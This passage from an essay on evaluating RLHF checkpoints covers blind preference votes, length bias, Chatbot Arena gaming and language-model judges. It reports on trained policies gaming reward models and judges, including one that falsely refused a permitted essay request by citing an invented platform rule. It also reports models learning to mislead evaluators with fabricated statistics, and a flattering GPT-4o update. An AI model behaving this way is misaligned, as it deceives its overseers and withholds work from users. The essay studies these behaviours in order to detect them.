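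The amount of text a prompt needs also varies. Borisov and colleagues handle this by writing the shortest sufficient answer to each of 304 simple prompts and counting only the characters a response uses beyond that length. A team could use that excess in place of total length, though only when people can agree on a minimum, which they can for a country's capital or a single command but not for an essay.

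### Reading reward and win rates together

Both win rates in the table below are for a later checkpoint against the best earlier one. "Above" and "below" mean that the margin of error excludes 50%. "Near" means that the margin includes 50%, which may only be because there were too few votes.

| Reward | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Above 50% | Above 50% | The answers improved by more than length explains. |
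| Higher | Above 50% | Near or below 50% | Length, or something that came with it, won the votes. Reading the answers will show whether it was useful detail or padding. |
| Higher | Near 50% | Near 50% | The reward rose without a detectable change in what people prefer. |
| Higher | Below 50% | Near or above 50% | Added length cost votes, unless the longest answers went to the prompts that the policy handled worst. |
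| Higher | Below 50% | Below 50% | Something besides length got worse, such as accuracy or clarity. |
| Unchanged | Above 50% | Above 50% | People value a change that the reward does not measure. |

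## When do blind raters reward the padding themselves?

In the top row of that table, the reward, the raw win rate and the adjusted win rate all favour the later checkpoint, and most teams would release it. But all three figures may be wrong for the same reason. One group of raters supplied the votes used to train the reward model, and another group tested it. If both groups like confident, decorated answers, the test will confirm the reward whether or not the answers are good.

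The main objection to blind preference evaluation is that raters may themselves reward padding. Blinding hides who wrote an answer but not how it looks, and appearance can be easier to improve than content. Style control adjusts for length and formatting, which removes some of the advantage of a better appearance, but it doesn't adjust for unearned certainty or compliments to the reader.

### A model tuned for the vote

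Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, in April 2025. A version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second in Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that Meta had tuned that version for conversation and that it was not the one people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

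Arena responded to questions about the ranking by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, gives the example of a user who asked what time it was. The reply listed several options in bullets, with bold text and emojis, and never answered the question.

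A Meta spokesperson said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. Arena's rules did not forbid such variants, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had correctly labelled this one "Experimental" but had not said that its result did not apply to the free model. Arena said in a statement, reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also changed its rules and acknowledged that style and tone had been an important factor, according to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun later told the *Financial Times*, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

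The drop of thirty places does not measure the effect of the padding, because the two versions may have differed in other ways that voters cared about, and a small difference in score can move a model many ranks. Trimming the experimental version's answers and putting them to a new vote would be a much better test. The episode does show that a developer can gain a great deal by tuning a model for blind votes, even though voters do not know whose model they are choosing.

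Some of those votes reward plain mistakes. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though that figure needs caution because the company has an interest in making free votes look bad. In one example that is easy to check, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan could overflow the round one.

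### Choosing among 27 variants

Meta had also tested variants privately before the release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 on the main Chatbot Arena and another 16 on its leaderboard for models that read images. Such testing lets a developer keep the highest-scoring variant and withdraw the others. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

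Picking the variant that wins a public vote is another case of best-of-n sampling, in which the candidates are whole models instead of answers and the public replaces the reward model. The winning variant may have been lucky in its votes, or voters may really like it more, and these two possibilities need different remedies.

Luck has rather little effect on a model's score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models stood between them on the leaderboard, but each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. In its reply to their paper, Arena estimated that picking the best of 50 tests would inflate a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the inflation would disappear as new votes came in.

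A rough calculation supports an estimate of that size. With 3,000 votes and no ties, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 13 points too high on average, which adds two percentage points to its predicted win rate against an equal opponent.

Real differences between variants could add much more. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing twenty, which is hard to reconcile. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, fairly objects that the result depends entirely on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Still, a 50-point gain from twenty variants requires only that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model that the team submitted scored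 1097 and 1059. Noise may account for part of that gap, but a spread of this size is clearly possible.

Arena sees no harm in such gains because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good defence if voters choose the better answer, but if they choose the longer and more cheerful one, picking the winner of 27 variants selects for length and cheer. Collecting new votes would correct for a variant that won by luck, but not for this bias, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

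In its first response, Arena said that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, though the experimental Maverick was evidently an exception. Willison raised the related objection that companies can still test dozens of models and publish only the winner, which encourages them to game the vote. Arena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

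Developers can also train on data they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have voted.

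### Confident answers and the errors in them

Visitors to Chatbot Arena decide how carefully to read. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid people specifically to look for errors, and an answer's tone still affected how many they found.

The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked the kinds of error in each answer. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

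| Style requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

Crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. A team that relied on the crowdworkers would have chosen the less accurate style, and collecting more of these ratings would only have made it more confident in that choice.

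This is partly because the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A policy that learns to write longer, firmer answers has more chances to make mistakes, and readers are less inclined to notice them.

The crowdworkers also missed most of the repetition, which is the error closest to padding. They found it in 3.2% of the complex answers, while the researchers found it in 15.2%. This is surprising because spotting repetition takes no outside knowledge. Perhaps difficult wording makes a repeated point look like a new one.

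These percentages are rough. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the 24.6% is roughly 14 answers, and they concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Earlier in the study, they combined four crowdworkers' marks by majority. If they did the same here, an error that only one crowdworker noticed would not have counted, and individual crowdworkers did better than the table suggests.

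The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But at the study's rates of pay, a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, which leaves little time to do so.

A separate group scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. These scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether a firm tone made answers seem better or good answers seemed firmer. In the first part of the study, a factual error lowered the overall score far less than a refusal did. Scores in that part rose with length only until repetition became a problem, so these raters did not reward padding without limit. Their preferences resemble the readers' curve in the earlier worked example, which rises and then falls.

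### More approval, no more correct answers

Hosking and colleagues used instructions to change the tone of the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human-style feedback would make wrong answers more convincing without anyone requesting it.

The researchers used two tasks on which they could check correctness independently. In the first, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled the correct answers. In the second, the model wrote short programs, and each counted as correct only if it passed all of its automatic tests, 34 on average.

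The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments in this task. For programming, the team rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. Human evaluators in a pilot study had tended to write two or three simple tests, so this reward was a simple approximation of how people check code.

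People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Raters earned more for correct judgements. They judged one answer at a time as right or wrong, so the results are approval rates, not win rates from paired comparisons.

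| | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

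The trained models had become better at arguing for their answers. In one example, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with a long passage of invented economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed, citing the "statement and statistics". Without the statistics, the answer would have been shorter and less persuasive. Their programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

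When Wen and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

#### The dispute over the setup

The paper presented all this as the result of ordinary training. Researchers who had planned to build on the work later examined the code and published a detailed critique. They found that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the model lacked the information to answer most questions. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without any of the story. So on most questions the model could do little except guess and argue well, and the reward models had little basis for rewarding anything but a good argument.

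The critics reran the version based on Arena votes, using a newer model that could take in the whole story. They also gave the reward model the story and had the policy reason before it answered. Reward and correctness then rose together. When they kept the new setup but removed the text again, correctness was much lower, though it still did not fall as the reward rose. The cuts alone therefore do not explain the original result, so the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. They found a milder form of the same fault in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the limit.

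The original team replied that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software. They said they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and they stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. But the paper had mentioned neither choice, and the imitation was extreme, because the real evaluators had access to the story.

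The critique makes the study weak evidence about how often normal training produces misleading models, but it weakens the findings about raters much less. People who had the story, a financial incentive and three minutes approved most of the wrong arguments, however the models came to write them. Any checkpoint that learns to write such arguments, through a bug or otherwise, could pass a similar blind test.

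### An update that users liked

When OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, users approved of it, but expert testers gave a warning. Flattery like this is often padding, because praising a question adds words but no information.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward from users' ratings. In OpenAI's assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

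For the live comparison, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they used it. Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery.

OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version. It has called the launch "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

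This case supports looking harder before release when expert testers and users disagree, but it doesn't show that testers should always overrule users. It is a single case, told with hindsight, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about every other release, those doubts are not much of a warning. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over such concerns even when user tests look good.

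### When to distrust a blind win

A blind win is weak evidence when raters had much less time than a proper check would take. At 240 words a minute, the stories in the question-answering study take about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had three. A team can make the same comparison for its own test. If checking an answer takes ten minutes and the median vote takes one, the votes mostly reflect how the answer reads.

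More time doesn't help raters with claims they have no means of checking, such as a made-up statistic about national research spending or, for raters without medical training, a confident diagnosis. It can help with claims anyone can work out, such as the size of a cake pan.

One-off judgements are also a poor guide to how people will feel about an assistant they use for months. Opening a reply by admiring the question may be pleasant at first, but it probably stops being pleasant by the two-hundredth reply. A rater who sees twenty pairs from many different prompts never gets that far. This is reasoning more than evidence, because none of these studies had the same people vote on the first day and again weeks later.

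All of this applies much less when the longer answer loses. If raters tend to like long, confident answers and still prefer the shorter one, they chose it despite their bias. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually rejected the lengthened answers, which is more convincing than an equally large majority for the longer answers would have been.

### What helps

Separate checks of correctness have the best evidence behind them. Wen and colleagues used answer keys and automatic tests to find a failure that human raters had missed, and rewarding true correctness largely avoided it. For a late checkpoint, someone can mark the errors in both answers to a sample of the prompts that raters voted on. If the checkpoint wins 58% of votes but its error rate has doubled, it has not improved. This method only works for questions whose answers someone can establish, which excludes much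 of what people ask for.

A reference answer is useful only if somebody has verified it. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the reference texts from their datasets alongside the models' answers. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 8.3% of the reference texts, a higher rate than for any of the four models in that part of the study. Some of those reports may have been wrong, but comparing answers with an unchecked reference still adds another source of mistakes.

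Expertise helps raters when they also have time to use it. The researchers in the assertiveness study found far more errors than the crowdworkers, but they were reading carefully and knew what to look for. The ten Python programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues had relevant skills but only ten minutes, and nine of them made more mistakes after the model had been trained. The study did not vary the time limit, so nobody knows whether an hour would have been enough.

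The only evidence on longer use is the GPT-4o update, and it is ambiguous. The fault became obvious within three days of the full release, so the number of users and the attention they paid may have mattered more than how long each of them used the model. OpenAI said it might add a phase in which volunteers try some models before launch. A smaller team could have a few dozen people work with each checkpoint for two weeks, without telling them which one they have, and then ask which they would keep.

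Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, as an automatic remedy. Probes of this kind had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but this one did little better than guessing on incorrect programs written by the researchers' own models.

A team can also measure how much its raters miss before relying on them. It inserts a known error or a redundant paragraph into copies of some good answers, pairs each copy with its original, and mixes these pairs in with the real ones. If raters choose the damaged answer nearly half the time, their blind preferences are very weak evidence about accuracy or padding. The inserted errors should be in confident prose, since those are the errors people overlook.

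## Can a language-model judge do the work of blind raters?

Developers would like judge models to replace blind raters because judges cost less, work faster and can test every checkpoint in a run without anyone recruiting more raters. In one medical training run at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, answers grew from roughly 350 words to roughly 960. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 45 hours to read one answer of each length for 500 prompts, not counting time to check the medical claims.

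A language-model judge may give high scores to the same faults as the reward does. That may be why the length-only policy described earlier did about as well with simulated annotators as the policy trained on a learned reward. Judge models have improved since that 2023 experiment, but newer studies still support only a limited role for them. They can help a team choose which checkpoints to show to human raters, but the raters still have to vote.

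### How a checklist becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied policies trained on a rubric reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each prompt has its own checklist. Criterion k has a weight w_k, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets it (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0). The reward is

R = [Σ⁺ w_k g_k + Σ⁻ |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|,

where Σ⁺ adds up the criteria with positive weights and Σ⁻ those with negative weights. A positive weight marks something the answer should contain, and a negative weight marks a fault, so an answer earns credit for avoiding it. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

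Suppose a checklist for the cake question gives 5 points for multiplying the quantities by one and a half, 3 for mentioning the longer baking time and 2 for suggesting a larger pan. A second version also deducts 2 points for false advice.

| Answer | Reward, first checklist | Reward, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| All three points, correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three points, plus a false claim | 1.00 | 0.83 |

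Even with the penalty, the long answer with a mistake scores well above the short correct one. A paragraph of padding would not change any of these numbers. In the Scale AI team's training data, every weight was positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, separately on medical and science questions. The team ran the training twice for each subject, once with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same checklists. The panel, which took no part in training, counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed.

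Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected. This exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's latest progress depends on the judge's mistakes.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
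| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Growth in answer length, medical | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Growth in answer length, science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, treated unstated points as implied, or accepted a related point in place of the exact one.

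A test on fixed answers would not have predicted such a large difference. The team compared the models' marks with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, scoring agreement out of 100 with equal weight for met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B and each member of the panel scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A judge that is only slightly worse on ordinary answers can therefore be much easier for a policy to exploit.

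HealthBench, a benchmark with checklists written by physicians, lends some outside support to the panel's view of the medical runs. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses, so this is a check on the checklists more than on the use of judge models.

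The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. At each checkpoint, they sampled ten answers to each prompt from the policy with the checklist, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write the same way without the checklist as with it. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. However, the measure cannot reveal anything the checklist leaves out, because its ideal is an answer written to the checklist.

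### The same panel with and without the checklist

The strong judge had marked the medical checklists fairly accurately, so the team asked whether the resulting answers were better overall. The panel of three models compared answers from the starting model and the final checkpoint on 500 prompts. It preferred the checkpoint on 85.8% of them when it had the checklist, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't.

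For the comparison without a checklist, each model rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. It saw every pair in both orders, and the team averaged the scores.

| Quality | Starting model | Final checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
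| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Because the models were the same both times, the reversal must come from the team's instructions. The instructions without the checklist told the judges to count false claims and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The judges also rated concision before giving their overall score, which may have made concision affect that score more. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but the researchers chose it, just as they chose the checklists.

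Blind human raters might have agreed or disagreed with the panel. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most factual errors, so ordinary readers might have preferred the more complete answers. Doctors with enough time might well have sided with the panel. The experts in the Scale AI study marked single criteria, so their marks support the panel's accuracy on checklists but provide little evidence about its overall verdicts.

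The size of the reversal also depends on the prompts. On HealthBench's questions, the same checkpoint's answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length, and its overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The panel still preferred the starting model, but on just 57% of prompts, excluding ties.

### What the checklists left out

The Scale AI team suspects that the checklists encouraged longer and less accurate answers. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to look for. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Almost half of the total weight was for specific statements, and most of the rest was for lists of items, disclaimers, or style. Criteria that penalised faults, such as false claims, carried only 8.6%.

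Such an imbalance is easy to create because a person writing a checklist can name the facts a good answer should mention but can't foresee every false or irrelevant thing a policy might add.

During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about faults that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for criteria about safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can meet many of the disclaimer criteria by adding the same sentence about consulting a doctor to every answer, whether or not the reader needs it.

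The team then checked whether answers that met more criteria were also longer. For each prompt, they compared checkpoints with that prompt's average, so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort the result. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but meeting more of these criteria had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false. This suggests that the extra errors come mainly from making more claims. Avoiding faults had no relation to length.

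These are correlations from a few training runs, each done once. To establish the cause, someone would have to train a policy on the same prompts with more weight on faults and see whether its answers stayed short and accurate. HealthBench has checklists that put more weight on faults, but it used them only for testing, so they do not establish the cause.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead hid a random 30% or 50% of the criteria during training, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on any one of them. Scores from a stronger judge improved on questions unlike the training data and did not fall on familiar ones. Reweighting the criteria gave worse scores than leaving the reward unchanged. Here too, the evidence of improvement came from a judge model.

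### Where judges and people disagree

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested a range of judge models for 12 biases, including one towards length, and found severe biases in most of the judges. Even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that choosing a more capable judge does not eliminate these problems.

Tests of this kind usually start from a list of suspected biases. *Auditing the Judge*, by Koo, Jung and colleagues, starts from human votes instead. They collected cases in which a judge model and people chose different answers, and searched them for features that might explain the difference. Then they took cases in which the judge and people had agreed, rewrote an answer to change one of those features, and counted how often the judge switched its choice.

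According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers began with 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the judges' choice in 28.6% of cases on average, compared with 15.4% for a professional tone and 8.3% for technical jargon. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's choice 36.6% of the time.

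A reversal is not always a mistake, since rewriting can make an answer better or worse and people might have changed their votes too. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the more structured answer about as often as reward models did. The 36.6% figure shows that GPT-4o's verdicts are unstable when length changes, but measuring how much of that is bias would require human votes on the same rewritten pairs. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so newer judges may do better or worse.

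Koo and colleagues also used regression to estimate each feature's effect and subtract it, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval does for length. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts in preference that the biases caused.

A language-model judge can agree well with people on one set of texts and badly on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judging method that had agreed closely with people on an earlier set of stories. People and judge models compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a task before answering, with stories by non-reasoning models. On stories from frontier models, five versions of the method picked the reasoning model's story in 87.4% to 98.8% of comparisons that had a winner, while people picked it in 58.0% of their votes.

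Language-model judges agreed with people 64.9% of the time on average. A judge that always chose the reasoning model's story would have matched people nearly 60% of the time. Raters' tastes also varied a good deal, and the judges' almost uniform verdicts did not reflect that variation.

Adding more judges helps less than expected because they tend to disagree with human votes on the same pairs. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three inexpensive judges with human votes on 2,351 pairs. All three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the pairs, whereas the figure would have been 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The study acknowledges that some of those votes were probably careless, and three competent judges would all disagree with a bad vote.

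The judges did better when the researchers averaged many votes to compare whole systems. Across 23 pairs of systems, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion only once. This is encouraging for choosing checkpoints, since a team needs to rank them correctly more than it needs the right verdict on every prompt. But two checkpoints from the same run are usually much more alike than two unrelated chatbots, so they are harder to rank.

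### Policies that fool several judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against a judge, which none of those comparisons had done. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of people. This "gold-standard" judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the strong judge at Scale AI.

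The team trained smaller models to predict the gold judge's score for an answer, from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's reasoning, wrote out their reasoning first. The team then trained policies against these smaller judges.

With judges that did not reason, the reward climbed towards the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. With reasoning judges, both scores rose together, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A developer who relied on the gold judge as an independent check would have concluded that the training had worked.

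The researchers then read the answers. In one prompt, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It added a marker to suggest its answer had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. They found the same strategy in more than 100 answers they inspected.

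These outputs also fooled a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on difficult general prompts, but a second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts. Those scores were already adjusted for style. Policies built on two other models scored lower on the benchmark.

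Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this exact pattern did not stop it. The usual test of a judge, agreement with the gold judge's scores, also failed to reveal the problem. One non-reasoning judge, given a checklist by the gold judge, scored slightly higher on this test than the best reasoning judge (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Policies trained against that non-reasoning judge still exploited its mistakes.

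Liu and colleagues did not collect blind votes, but a few would probably have exposed the problem, because a person who asks for an essay can see when the response doesn't contain one. Human raters have many weaknesses, but these weaknesses differ enough from a judge model's that the same trick is unlikely to work on both.

Such extreme behaviour is easy to recognise once someone looks. To study subtler cases, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL. It adds a known bias to a judge's score, so that researchers can see when a policy begins to exploit it. The reward is

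biased score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The planted features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing and praise for the answer itself. Length was not among them, although blessings and self-praise are both forms of padding.

The team planted a bias toward each of the four features in training on instruction-following and on healthcare questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of these eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Within each subject, it exploited a feature sooner if good answers in early training already tended to have it. In instruction-following, it began exploiting favoured words at step 116 and self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, at step 478. If the pattern holds for length, a policy should exploit a judge's preference for long answers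 early, because good answers are often longer. However, six runs with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

Another judge would have missed the flaws in some of the resulting policies. After training on instruction-following with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for one trained without it, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5. The team suspects that the benchmark's judge also rewarded the self-praise, but the difference is small, and in healthcare the self-praising policy scored lower on both tests.

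### Using a judge to screen checkpoints

A team can estimate what a judge's verdicts mean by having it compare pairs on which people have already voted. Let s be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the later checkpoint's answer when the rater also picked it. Let f be the share on which it picks the later answer when the rater picked the earlier one. If people prefer the later checkpoint at a rate p, the judge will prefer it at a rate

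J = s p + f (1 − p), which rearranges to p = (J − f) / (s − f).

Suppose that 300 blind votes give s = 90% and f = 50%. The judge picks the later answer in 90% of the cases where people preferred it, but also in half of the cases where they rejected it, perhaps because that answer is longer. If the judge then picks a new checkpoint's answer on 66% of 500 prompts, the estimated human win rate is (0.66 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 40%, so the new checkpoint is probably worse than the earlier one.

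That estimate has a margin of error of about 16 points because all three rates are uncertain, compared with less than 6 for 300 direct votes on the new checkpoint. More verdicts from the judge would narrow that margin only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of human votes. A judge whose s and f are far apart would give a much narrower margin.

Human labels can still be more useful than extra judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes using human labels to correct judges that assessed feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. After about 200 hours of human labelling, a regression reduced the judges' largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best combination of judges. The feedback came from 14 existing models, none of which had been trained against these judges.

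Training against a reward makes the problem harder because s and f can change. Suppose the next checkpoint pads its answers more, f rises to 60%, and the human win rate falls to 20%. The judge will still prefer the new answers on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 66% of prompts. That is the same rate as before, although the human win rate has halved, and only new human votes would reveal the change.

A judge is most useful for deciding where to use blind raters' votes. It should come from a different model family than the one that supplied the reward, and see each pair in both orders. *Rubric Dropout* used such a judge to score the policy every 20 steps, and found on two pairs of benchmarks that the training judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's had peaked. A team that sees such a peak can ask people to compare the checkpoints on either side of it. It should also collect votes on the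 final checkpoint even if the judge's score never falls, because the gold judge's scores kept rising for the policy that Liu and colleagues found refusing to write essays.

Language models can also look for changes that a win rate would miss. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads a run's prompts, answers, checklists and rewards, and compares early answers with late ones to find a habit that has become more common. The researchers did not tell it which bias they had planted. In five of the six runs with reward hacking, it placed the start of the hacking within 16 steps of the researchers' estimate, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. In a run where answers are getting longer, such an agent could identify a recurring disclaimer or closing offer of help. Blind raters could then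 compare the answers with and without it.

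## What should be done when the reward rises and blind preference falls?

A team whose blind raters reject the latest checkpoint can go back to an earlier one the same day. Fixing the reward takes longer because the team must first find out which feature of the answers raises it. The diagnostic table helps show whether that feature is length or something else, and small edits to the answers can then identify it.

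### Finding the feature

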